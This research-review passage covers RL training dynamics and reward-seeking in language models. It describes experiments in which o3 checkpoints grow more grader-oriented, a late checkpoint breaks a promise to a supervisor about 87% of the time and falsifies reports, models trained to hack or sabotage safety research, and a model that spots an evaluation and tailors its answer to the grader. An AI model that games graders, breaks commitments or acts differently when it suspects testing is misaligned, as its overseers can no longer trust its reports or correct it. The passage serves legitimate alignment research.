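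When suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the final models followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right 25% of the time or less, suggestions had almost no effect on the final models. This resembles Steinhardt's threshold for deception, since a moderate difference in what was rewarded produced nearly opposite behaviour. But this compares separate runs, so it shows that the outcome was sensitive to the training data, not that any one model changed abruptly. The sum of the covariances matched the final change in each condition to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion always decided the answer.

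A second experiment provides better evidence about speed. The team trained a Qwen model with 2 billion weights on arithmetic word problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 internal features found with a sparse autoencoder. Training generally made features linked to correct answers more active and those linked to wrong answers less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

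The curves had no long plateau at the start because the team had chosen features that were already active in at least 10% of answers. The team also trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature activity, and the averages changed because the model wrote different texts. A fast change in a model's average internal activity therefore need not mean that the model has changed how it represents anything.

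Researchers can use the equation to explain a change between two checkpoints, but not to predict the next change. To predict a whole run, they would need to know how the covariance will change as the model starts producing different answers.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework with a similar purpose. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

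Suppose training consists of 500 batches, each drawn from one kind of task, and a useful strategy becomes 2% stronger whenever a batch reinforces it. A local trick works on only one kind of task, whereas a general strategy works on all of them but starts 10,000 times weaker.

With five kinds of task, 100 of the 500 batches reinforce each local trick, making it about 7 times stronger. All 500 reinforce the general strategy, making it about 20,000 times stronger, but it starts so much weaker that it ends at only about 2 times the trick's starting strength, and the trick is still ahead. With 50 kinds of task, only 10 batches reinforce each trick, which ends at about 1.2 times its starting strength, so the general strategy is stronger on every kind of task.

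*Physics of RL* found this trade-off in its toy model. When the variety of the training and the initial probability of reward-seeking were both plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separated the runs that reward-seeking dominated from those it didn't. This means that making up for each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

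The variety of training tasks affects the speed of a change as well as its direction, because a general strategy could become common in every kind of task within the same short period, while local tricks spread at different times. However, the arithmetic above assumes perfect transfer, meaning that a success on one kind of task strengthens the strategy just as much on the others. If a model learns to think about graders separately for coding, conversation and mathematics, the general strategy loses much of its advantage.

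Reward-seeking is also not the only tendency that can help across many tasks. In a discussion of *Physics of RL*, one commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too. Careful, honest work is useful on many kinds of task, so training on varied tasks should strengthen it too. Reward-seeking has an extra advantage only where thinking about the grader gets more reward than trying to do the task well, for example when the tests contain errors.

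### Does the preference for the grader rise in steps?

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in o3, a reasoning model, during a real training run at OpenAI that was for capabilities only, with no safety training. An aligned model and a reward-seeker behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the team changed what the model believed about the grader.

They did this by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded one style of Python code and that users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader gap is how often a given style is used by the copy whose documents implied that the grader rewarded it, minus how often the other copy uses it.

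Having two parties with opposite preferences is important because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might infer that users shared it. Models often made this kind of inference in earlier trials.

The team used three choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This required 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other three parties changed comparatively little.

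The rise was nearly continuous from one checkpoint to the next on two of the four main tests. On the other two it was smaller, and for some pairs of parties the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The average therefore looks more like a gradual trend than a single jump. But with only four checkpoints, a change that took 200 training steps between two of them would look gradual. Averaging over 14 tests and three styles would also smooth out jumps that came at different times.

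The largest change was in honesty, which the team compared only at an early and a late checkpoint. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
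| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking its promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late model had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading the documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The effect also grew between checkpoints in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

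Part of the rise might have come from the model getting better at using the documents. On ten of the coding tests, the late checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early one. An early model that cared just as much about reward might not have connected what it had read to the task. However, all four checkpoints could recall the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked, and the grader gap was still larger at the late checkpoint when the team compared reasoning of similar length. A general improvement in using the documents should also have widened the gaps between the other parties.

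The early checkpoint also showed some reward-seeking. On tests designed to provoke it, both the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The run may have strengthened an existing tendency, and the first measurement may have come too late to show when it began.

The rise may also be specific to certain kinds of training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. o3's training may have been longer or more varied, which would fit Apollo's prediction, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to test that prediction.

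### A new strategy or a new aim?

In both the cheating example and Steinhardt's, a strategy can take over without any change in the model's goals. Even a model that aimed only to repeat what had worked before would follow the same curve.

Rates of hacking, false claims about tools and agreement with wrong suggestions measure how common these behaviours are. Anthropic's experiment comes closer to detecting a change in the model's goals, because sabotaging safety research would not have helped it pass its coding tests. But a model that had taken on the character of a cheat might sometimes sabotage work without consistently pursuing any goal.

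The grader gap can distinguish reward-seeking from habit, because a habit should not change when the model learns something new about its grader. Højmark and colleagues also measured the gap in two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. For one choice of coding style, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to hack can therefore come with a large or small increase in reward-seeking.

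The grader gap cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from a schemer, since both would follow the grader's preference in these tests. If a model that valued approval suddenly became a schemer halfway through a run, the gap might not change.

Researchers could try to tell a reward-seeker from a schemer by convincing the model that graders no longer had power over it, because a schemer would then have no reason to please them. But capable models often suspect they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognised the choice between grader and user as an evaluation, then sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that.
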